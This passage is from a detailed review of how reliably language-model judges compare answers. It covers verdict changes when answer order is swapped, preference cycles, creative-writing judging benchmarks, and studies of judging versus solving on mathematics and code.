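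In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the answers, for five of the 13 judges. The category figures are for the hard set.

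| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Factual accuracy | Precise constraints | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 | 43.3 | 57.1 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 58.5 | 21.4 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
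| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 65.3 | 58.1 | 60.8 |

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases". That is about right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5-Chat's failure rate in their results is 43.6%. Newer models have since replaced both.

Mathematics was among the steadiest categories for the four larger judges and the least steady for Llama-3.1-8B. A capable judge can check a solution, and when all six solutions are correct it can call a tie in both orders, which counts as stable. Llama probably couldn't tell which solutions were right. The difference between categories may therefore come from how well a judge can tell which answers are correct and how often it calls ties, rather than from how firmly it holds its criteria.

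Twenty graduate students also compared answers to 50 questions, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. Their verdicts differed between orders for 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. These rates measure how often two people disagreed, which could happen even if each student was consistent. The models' rates measure how often the same model changed its verdict. Consistency is easier for one judge than agreement is for two, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower rates don't show that it is more consistent than a person.

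### Chance, answer order or a change of criteria

A verdict may change between two runs by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials.

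The judges were unstable in different categories. On coding, the average was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, while on reasoning it was 11% and 32%. No category had more than four questions and the differences between categories were not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that judges are less steady on some kinds of task than on others.

Variation of this size could explain much of what Sage found. If 15% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differ at random from its usual verdict, and ties never occur, two runs will disagree about 26% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), even if the order of the answers has no effect. That is as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the hard set.

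Feng and colleagues' other tests suggest that chance played a smaller part. They had a judge compare each of 800 pairs 20 times and estimated that a verdict matches the pair's most common one at least 97% of the time. If that also holds for the hard set, chance alone would make the two orders disagree on at most about 6% of pairs. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of hard pairs on which Qwen3-4B changed its verdict stayed at about 38%. If random sampling had caused most of the changes, the share should have been lower at the lowest temperature.

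Yagubyan's figures may partly reflect the order of the answers, which varied at random between trials. At a temperature of zero, the average share of dissenting verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A steady preference for one position could produce Sage's results without any change of criteria. A judge might score both answers by one fixed standard, add 0.3 to the score of whichever comes first, and pick the answer with the higher total. Its verdict would then change with the order whenever the original scores differ by less than 0.3. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, this happens for 8% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 1, because the answers are more alike, it happens for 24%. These figures are close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.2% and 25.0%.

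Judges that changed more of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed also tended to have higher error rates on RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.89 across the 13 judges). Difficulty telling which answer is better would explain this, since a judge that can't tell has little besides order to go by.

But the order of the answers might also change the judge's criteria, as may have happened when GPT-4 compared the two answers about business etiquette in Japan. A swap test gives the same result for a judge that adds a bonus to the first answer's score and for one that takes its criteria from the first answer.

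In practice, Sage's ranking measure adds little information about situational preference, although it looks better suited to finding it because it covers all the pairs for a question. When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, at least one of the two verdicts has to change whatever the ranking is. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25.0% of the 15 pairs per question in the hard set, which requires at least 3.75 changes per question, and the measured average was 4.08. Across the 13 judges, this minimum accounts for between 89% and 98% of the changes needed, so the ranking measure mostly counts order effects a second time. Any cycles would appear in the remaining changes, but those also include conflicts between ties and wins.

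Feng and colleagues tested for situational preference more directly by having the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. The share of verdicts that changed with the order fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a ranking fell by 11.0%. Both reductions are relative, so a rate of 25% would fall to about 21%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges show "extreme situational preferences", but most of the instability remained even when the judge had the same written criteria for every pair.

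The rubric may also have helped by making the judge think about the question before comparing answers. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also became more consistent when Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high. A control could test this by having the judge write a new rubric for every pair. If one rubric for all 15 pairs still worked better, the likely reason would be that it kept the criteria constant.

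The 16.1% and 11.0% also imply that the part of the ranking measure left over after order effects grew. For a judge that started with Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures on the hard set, that part would rise from 0.33 to 0.48 changes per question. This could happen without the rubric making the judge less consistent. A pair with contradictory verdicts can usually fit any ranking with one change. Once the judge consistently picks one winner, the pair can conflict with other verdicts and reveal a cycle.

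Running the judge several times and taking the most common verdict removes some of the variation. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the result of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the judge changes its criteria from pair to pair in the same way on every run. It also doesn't settle which prompt to use. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of those cases were already close to evenly split.

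### Cycles after the order effect is reduced

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the preferences of two judges from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. They averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers, treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted every set of three verdicts that no ranking could fit.

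GPT-4-Turbo gave verdicts that did not fit a single ranking of the three models' answers on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. Many of these cases depended on ties, and the figures fell to 0.2% and 2.9% when Xu and colleagues removed the tie range. A judge with a fixed standard would show the same pattern if it called small differences ties.

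For the closely matched models, on 217 instructions, each of GPT-4-Turbo's three verdicts favoured the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one of those instructions produced verdicts that no ranking could fit, compared with 67 of the remaining 588. Xu and colleagues still attribute part of the problem to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which they think can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality. One case in 217 is weak support for this explanation, but it doesn't count much against it either, because the 217 instructions probably leave out most of the near-equal answers, where small changes in the criteria would show.

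Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. The number of failures fell from 68 to 64, and with the tie range removed, it stayed at 23. They suggest the checklist may have been too coarse to separate similar answers, but the result gives little support to the idea that fixing the criteria removes cycles.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict had a larger effect, but it raised the number of failures from 68 to 153, even though the verdicts depended less on the order of the answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly found that judges were more accurate but less transitive when they reasoned step by step before comparing answers. Written reasoning might lead a judge to focus on whatever difference stands out in each pair, which would be situational preference. It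 may also make the judge's preferences more extreme, so that contradictory verdicts in the two orders average out to a tie more often.

Sage's evidence on the effect of written explanations is mixed. When Feng and colleagues removed the explanation, the share of hard pairs on which DeepSeek-V3 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed fell from 46.7% to 34.9%. For Qwen3-30B, it rose from 41.3% to 64.9%. If explanations generally caused judges to change their criteria, removing them should have lowered the share for both models.

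*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports cycles in verdicts when judges assessed only coherence. Fewer than 5% of the possible cycles occurred overall, but 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the judge, had at least one. A judge can therefore produce cycles without switching between qualities such as accuracy and brevity. It may still be switching between aspects of coherence, such as sentence order and the links between sentences, or choosing almost at random between equally coherent texts.

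A lack of cycles also doesn't show that the standard is good, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. With the tie range removed, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts failed to fit a ranking on at most 2.0% of instructions, although for more than 96% of instructions at least one verdict depended on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that its averaged verdicts still usually fit a ranking because of other fixed biases, such as a preference for length.

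These inconsistencies affect totals less than single verdicts, but they can still change rankings. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. But when each model served in turn as the baseline, the fixed opponent for the others, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A leaderboard that uses one baseline, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, can therefore rank two close models in either order, depending on the baseline.

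### The claim of a stable internal rubric

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric" because its direct comparisons matched the marks it gave to single answers. This test is relevant to situational preference because a judge marking a single answer sees no rival answer that could influence its criteria. If the criteria shifted with the rival in comparisons, some of the judge's choices should contradict its marks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's choices rarely contradicted its marks when neither method produced a tie.

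But most of those pairs had a clear winner, and GPT-4 was much less consistent on close ones. When GPT-3.5 had written both answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison of marks and choices with newer judges. On the easy set, the two methods agreed on 77.7% of pairs for GPT-5-Chat and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard set, the figures were 41.5% and 32.5%. The last figure is about the level of agreement expected if wins, losses and ties were assigned at random with equal probability.

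This seems to contradict a stable rubric, but agreement also falls if the judge gives two similar answers the same mark and then picks one when it has to compare them. Yagubyan's judges did something similar when they gave the two sets of answers average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 but usually picked a winner in direct comparisons.

Ties may also explain some of the differences between categories. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks and choices agreed on 78.5% of pairs about factual accuracy but only 34.4% of pairs about safety. The judge may use different criteria when it compares two replies to a risky request than when it marks them. It may also give every refusal the same mark, then choose between refusals by tone or detail.

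A researcher could separate these explanations by averaging many marks for each answer, which would make ties rare, and by controlling how the answers differ. For example, the researcher could write six versions of one answer that differ in accuracy and length by known amounts. If the judge accepts the same loss of accuracy for a given cut in length in every pair, its standard is stable for that question. If the rate changes from pair to pair, and changes the same way when the researcher repeats the test with each pair in both orders, the judge has a situational preference that neither chance nor position can explain.

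## Writing: what the judge uses when no answer is correct

In most kinds of request, GPT-4-Turbo gave the most weight to the absence of severe errors. But if two poems about a grandmother's broken refrigerator are both free of errors, a judge has to choose between them on other grounds. Creative writing therefore shows whether judges have a standard of taste and whether readers share it.

### Pairs matched for correctness

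In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to take errors out of the comparison. Two writing instructors planned tasks in 51 categories, such as fairy tales, slogans and product manuals, grouped into eight genres. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every task, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for serious faults in grammar, fact or relevance.

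Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the answers from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

In tests by Ying and colleagues, fourteen language models from 2025, prompted to judge creativity, style and emotional resonance, picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Four standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a score, averaged 52.7%. Three reward models that reason before scoring averaged about 64.6% across English and Chinese. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues report for this type is the best model's English result, and that model scored 73.3% in Chinese.

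Ying and colleagues call the first two averages indistinguishable from chance, but those averages combine judges with very different scores. On 1,200 pairs, a guessing judge would usually score between 47% and 53%. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low for guessing, so it evidently had a preference that often conflicted with the annotators'.

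The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 prompted judges in each genre, calculated from their individual scores. The numbers of pairs are inferred from the published percentages.

| Genre | English accuracy | English pairs | Chinese accuracy | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 62% | 242 | 46% | 107 |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 227 | 38% | 118 |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 128 | 61% | 59 |
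| Fiction | 53% | 321 | 66% | 172 |
| Humour | 49% | 205 | 45% | 109 |
| Poetry | 65% | 25 | 56% | 11 |
| Scripts | 32% | 23 | 62% | 11 |
| Role-playing | 50% | 29 | 47% | 13 |

Individual models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, and one reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Ying and colleagues conclude that models rely on brittle rules of thumb for each genre. But the extremes come from the genres with the fewest pairs. The 18.2% is 2 correct out of 11 pairs. Guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, so one such score among more than 300 is unremarkable.

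The large genres are better evidence that accuracy really varies by genre. All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing and above 50% on Chinese fiction. In English they did better on promotional writing than on fiction, so no simple rule about which genres judges are accurate on fits both languages. Different people labelled the two sets, and their tastes may have shaped the pattern as much as the judges' standards did.

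The pairs are also less closely matched than the paper claims. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The median rejected Chinese text scored 1, which the annotators' guide reserves for writing with significant problems, such as a rigid template or awkward wording. Many of the judges' mistakes therefore went beyond fine points of taste.

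Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 263 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi K2.6 55.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on scored highest, at 63.9%.

Judges with similar scores can have different problems. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that changed its verdict matched the annotators in exactly one of the two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62.0% of pairs and Kimi K2.6 on 10.6%. These figures imply that, on the remaining pairs, DeepSeek picked the annotators' choice 72% of the time and Kimi 57%. DeepSeek's preferences seem to overlap partly with the annotators', but its verdict often depends on the order, perhaps when the texts are close in quality. Kimi's preferences are steady but have little to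 do with the annotators'.

Telling the judges what to look for barely changed their accuracy on creative writing. Across the eight judges that Chen and colleagues tested, the average was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. But on one collection of long research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. The words "original" and "engaging" may be too vague to guide a judge, or the judge may understand them differently from the annotators.

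### Judges and professional writers

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) compared judges mainly with people who write or study writing. They combined five collections containing 4,729 pairs of texts. Experts labelled four, and visitors to Chatbot Arena labelled the fifth. The researchers also trained their own judges on 1,000 model-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, counting the edited version as better. The table shows how often three judges picked the preferred text.

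| Material | GPT-4o | o3 | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing against AI writing | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer stories by people and models | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Model drafts and expert edits | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors against students imitating them | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

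GPT-4o was right on only 7.5% of these pairs, so reversing all its verdicts would make it right on 92.5%. It did have a standard, because it could tell the two kinds of writing apart almost perfectly and preferred the kind that the experts rejected. In the weighted-sum model, it detected the differences well but gave them the opposite weights to the experts'.

In one of the paper's examples, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. It called Ernaux's descriptions literal and praised its own paragraph as tighter, smoother and emotionally deeper, which suggests that such a judge rewards these qualities. The expert edits removed faults such as clichés, ornate prose and needless exposition. Although o3 was a much stronger judge than GPT-4o on the other material, it agreed with the experts on only 41.4% of the pairs involving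 such edits.

Labelled examples can change these preferences. With five in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 39.5% when comparing human with AI writing, and from 47.7% to 67.3% when comparing authors' writing with students'. Its average accuracy rose to 54.3%, and adding more examples did not raise it further.

### Whether reasoning supplies a standard

Ying and colleagues infer from their best reward model that judging taste requires written reasoning. Their other results give this little support. A second reasoning reward model, also with seven billion parameters, scored 56.8% in English, 25 points below the best one. Among the prompted judges, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy (0.08). Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason before answering, beat o3 by more than 20 points in English.

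The experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect because they trained the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, in several ways. It scored 57.6% on the whole benchmark when trained on pairs of paragraphs alone, and 67.3% when also trained to write an explanation with its verdict. But a version that read explanations during training, and neither read nor wrote any during the test, scored 70.2%. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that writes no explanations, scored highest of all. Explanations evidently helped Llama learn the experts' preferences, but it did not need to reason when judging.

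Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *LitBench*, using stories from Reddit. They trained two kinds of reward model on 43,827 pairs of stories, one that produced only a score and one that generated its verdict as text. Both matched readers' preferences 78% of the time.

A judge that had learned a general standard of good writing should also do well on material unlike its training data. ModernBERT's results on such material are mixed. It was nearly perfect at choosing human over AI writing, but so was Pangram, a commercial program that only detects AI text, so much of ModernBERT's success may come from recognising AI prose. It scored 67.3% on pairs by two human writers, which suggests that it learned something more, though o3 did equally well without special training. Its accuracy was close to chance when predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, so at best it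 learned the standard of one group of readers.

### Seven readers and five judges

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used more readers per pair, so their agreement can be measured. The models wrote stories of about 500 words from 20 premises. Each of the 60 pairs compared a story by a model trained to reason (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) with one by its counterpart from the same company (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology read all the pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, power to provoke emotion and narrative complexity, and then overall.

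The automated judge had five configurations, four built on Llama models from 2024 and one on Qwen3.5. Each scored every story separately from 1 to 5. For each of the five qualities, the researchers used the configuration that had best matched human ratings of an older set of stories. The higher average across the qualities decided the overall winner.

The readers gave 55.2% of their overall votes to the reasoning models, while the judge preferred those models in 59 of 60 pairs. Averaged over the five qualities and the overall choice, the judge agreed with the majority of readers 64.9% of the time. It agreed with them 30.0% of the time on the overall choice between the DeepSeek models. Since the judge nearly always picked the reasoning model, these agreement rates mostly reflect how often the majority preferred that model too.

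The premise for one pair of stories was to hide something from the reader until the end. GPT-4o wrote about a young woman with a photograph of her brother, who turns out to be dead. GPT-5 wrote a second-person monologue whose speaker turns out to be the house that someone is leaving. Five of the seven readers preferred GPT-4o's story overall, and all seven found it stronger on empathy, although five found GPT-5's more engaging and more complex. All five judge configurations preferred GPT-5's story on every quality.

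A 5–2 vote is weak evidence that the judges were wrong, because seven people flipping coins would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. The evidence is stronger for another pair, where all seven readers preferred DeepSeek-V3's story but the judge preferred DeepSeek-R1's. One reader complained that R1's story took too long to reach the premise. Even so, coin flips would produce about one unanimous vote in 60 pairs, and the readers produced only three.

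The readers disagreed too often for any judge to match their individual choices well. Two readers made the same overall choice only 51.9% of the time, about what we would expect if every pair of stories split readers 60–40. With that split, a judge that always picked the more popular story would match a single reader only about 60% of the time. The actual judge matched about 55% of individual votes, not far below this limit.

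However, the judge chose DeepSeek-R1 over V3 in 95% of pairs, while readers gave R1 42.9% of their votes, so disagreement does not explain the judge's preference. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (correlation −0.70), but R1's and V3's sentences were about equally long, so something else must also have affected its choices.

The researchers think the readers weighed the qualities differently. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%, a difference too large to be chance. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice also closely followed at least one of the five qualities. But the same pattern would appear if a reader formed a general impression first and then filled in the other answers to match. No reader judged a pair twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences in taste from choices a reader might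 reverse the next day.

### Whether there is a human standard to match

Ying and colleagues think the judges have no adequate way to represent and weigh originality, style and emotional effect. The psychological-depth study suggests that agreement could also be low because readers of closely matched stories share no standard that a judge could apply. The level of agreement also depends heavily on which readers supply the labels.

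*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When an ordinary model wrote from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing for quality, with odds of about eight to one, while the other readers preferred the AI writing. Agreement on quality, corrected for chance, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. The trained readers may have agreed partly because they shared a liking for human prose, and may have agreed less about which particular excerpts were good. But even a shared liking means that they noticed similar features and agreed on whether those features made the writing better or worse.

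*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists four earlier comparisons of AI and human writing, which show a similar division. Ordinary readers judged two of them and preferred the AI writing both times, once over the work of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Literary experts judged the other two and preferred the professional writers in both.

Experts also agree more when they assess many specific features. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW) asks 14 yes-or-no questions about a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), raters agree moderately on single questions and strongly on the total. Nine professional writers tested the judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on expert edits. When its scores for two texts differed by no more than half a point out of ten, a writer preferred the higher-scoring text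 55% of the time. When the scores differed by more than three points, this rose to 80%. The judge could hardly have learned to predict these choices if the writers shared no standard, though the experts who made the training edits had similar backgrounds.

A judge can therefore be wrong by the standard of trained writers even if the general public has no settled standard. Disagreement among readers also doesn't explain some failures. If the labels were arbitrary, judges would score about 50% on them, but GPT-4o scored 7.5%. Nor would disagreement make a judge reverse its verdict when someone swaps the order of the texts.

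The choice of labels may also explain why judges did better on LitBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no special training, chose the story that readers preferred in 73% of 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. Votes from many readers may reflect broader tastes than scores from three annotators, and the stories may have differed more in quality. Ying and colleagues object that such votes also reflect popularity and the time of posting, so a judge could match them without recognising the better story.

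Judges come much closer to human annotators when the requirements for the writing are stated. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) scores texts on whether they meet detailed requirements. Scores from Qwen2.5-72B, a model then about a year and a half old, correlated with the benchmark's labels at 93.6 out of 100, compared with 95.7 for human annotators. This suggests that reading a long text and checking it against a brief is not the main difficulty.

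Where the instructions leave a choice open, judges may settle on one answer while experts remain divided. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination, using the same official rules and reference answers. On the 10 answers for which the rules settled both disputed issues, all 29 raters gave similar marks. On the other five, one examiner differed from the other two, and 22 of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two who agreed. Across all 15 answers, agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 among three of the strongest models and 0.36 among the examiners. The models were more consistent largely because they followed the majority's interpretation, although the rules did not exclude the third examiner's.

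## Reasoning and code: caring about correctness and being able to see it

The Thai examiners disagreed because the official rules left some issues open. A sum, though, has only one value, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so researchers can tell which answer is right without asking readers. If a judge picks the wrong answer, it may have missed the error, or detected it but given more weight to something else, such as style.

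### How a wrong answer misleads a judge

In the 2023 mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers when it solved the problem first, and fewer still when the prompt included a reference solution. It sometimes misjudged answers to problems it could solve, such as the total price of the books. Another such question stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and asked whether bananas cost more than both. Two models answered "false". GPT-4 called both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, although it correctly answered "true" when given the question alone.

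GPT-4 judged both answers correct, so it chose between them on clarity alone. A reader who saw only its choice might conclude that it puts clarity above correctness, because a missed error can produce the same verdict as a preference for style.

The candidate answers mislead the judge because a language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. With the default prompt, that text already includes the answers when the judge begins to explain its verdict. In the bookshop example, GPT-4 declared the wrong total correct before it did the arithmetic, and its calculation then ended at the same wrong total.

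A judge can be told to solve the problem before giving its verdict, but the candidate answers are still in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's own solution often repeated the candidates' exact mistakes, so they had it write a reference solution separately, without the answers in the prompt. This works only if the reference is right. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake as a candidate when it works alone, the reference will confirm the wrong answer.

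A judge can also go wrong by adopting one candidate's method as the test for the other. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One candidate answered 10. The other also found f(8) = 2, but halved the original x-coordinate and gave the point (2, 2), with a sum of 4.

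Qwen got 10 when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, it agreed that both candidates had found f(8) = 2, but it praised the second for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates" and marked the first wrong, saying that (8, 2) didn't follow from that adjustment. Its explanation was entirely about correctness, but it failed to use the facts it had, which were enough to judge the answers correctly.

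### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both answers, they usually have a similar style, so a judge has little besides correctness to base its choice on.

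Tan and colleagues also propose that judges in every task consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1 + 1 = 2", which is true but doesn't address the question. Under this strict order, unlike in a weighted sum, better style can't make up for an error.

Each judge compares every pair in both orders. Its verdict counts as right if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing. A judge that picks an answer arbitrarily and sticks to it would be expected to score 50%, but one that flips a coin each time will be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge that scores near 50% can therefore have some real ability but be very inconsistent.

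The table shows scores for four models given the same prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini appears twice, with low and high reasoning effort.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
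| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score by about 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge. An improved ability to tell whether an answer is correct would explain this pattern, because a judge with more time can work through a logic puzzle or trace a program, but can't supply a fact it never learned. If the extra effort had only made o3-mini give more weight to correctness, there would be no obvious reason for the gain on knowledge to be so much smaller.

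Judges also had trouble with pairs they had written themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.8% when judging a new set of 270 pairs of its own answers, compared with 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs. Self-preference can't explain the drop, because Claude had written both answers in every pair. Claude probably missed errors because of the same gaps in understanding that led it to make them. But the questions were different too, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, so part of the drop may be because the new pairs were harder to judge.

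All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeJudgeBench* that by July 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs, so they built a harder test.

### Solving compared with judging

If missed errors cause most wrong verdicts, a model should judge best on the problems it can solve. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Overall, each model's accuracy in answering them was within seven percentage points of its score as a judge, but mathematics and coding differed.

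| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper's solving scores for Llama in mathematics and reasoning seem to have changed places, since neither equals a whole number of questions in its own column. The table gives the corrected figure.)

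In mathematics, all four models were better at judging than at solving, though Llama was ahead by only one question. In coding, all four were better at solving, and Gemini's judging score of 26.2% is about what coin flips would produce. A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, so a judge can solve it once and compare. Two correct programs may have almost nothing in common, so even a judge that has written a good program still has to work out what each candidate does, including on inputs not given in the question.

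These percentages don't show whether a model correctly judges the problems it can solve. Sun and colleagues tested this by having 12 models solve and judge the same questions from MMLU-Pro (college-level subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), all of which have known answers. They also repeated the judging with the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three sets for four general models. The R1 models are versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

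| Model | Solved | Judged correctly | Misjudged, among those solved | Judged correctly with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 82.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 30.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 16.0% | 94.4% |

Each of the 12 models misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems it had solved, which Sun and colleagues call the solve-to-judge gap. Lucky guesses inflate this gap. GPQA questions offer four options, so a model with no knowledge would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.0%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 70% of its correct solutions would be luck, and there is little reason to expect it to judge those problems well.

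MATH isn't multiple-choice, so guessing matters much less there. Qwen2.5-7B still misjudged 33.7% of the MATH problems it had solved. The published figures imply that it also misjudged about 32% of those it hadn't solved, so being able to solve a problem didn't help it as a judge. The larger R1 model judged more accurately when it could solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, it misjudged about 17% of the problems it had solved and 40% of the others.

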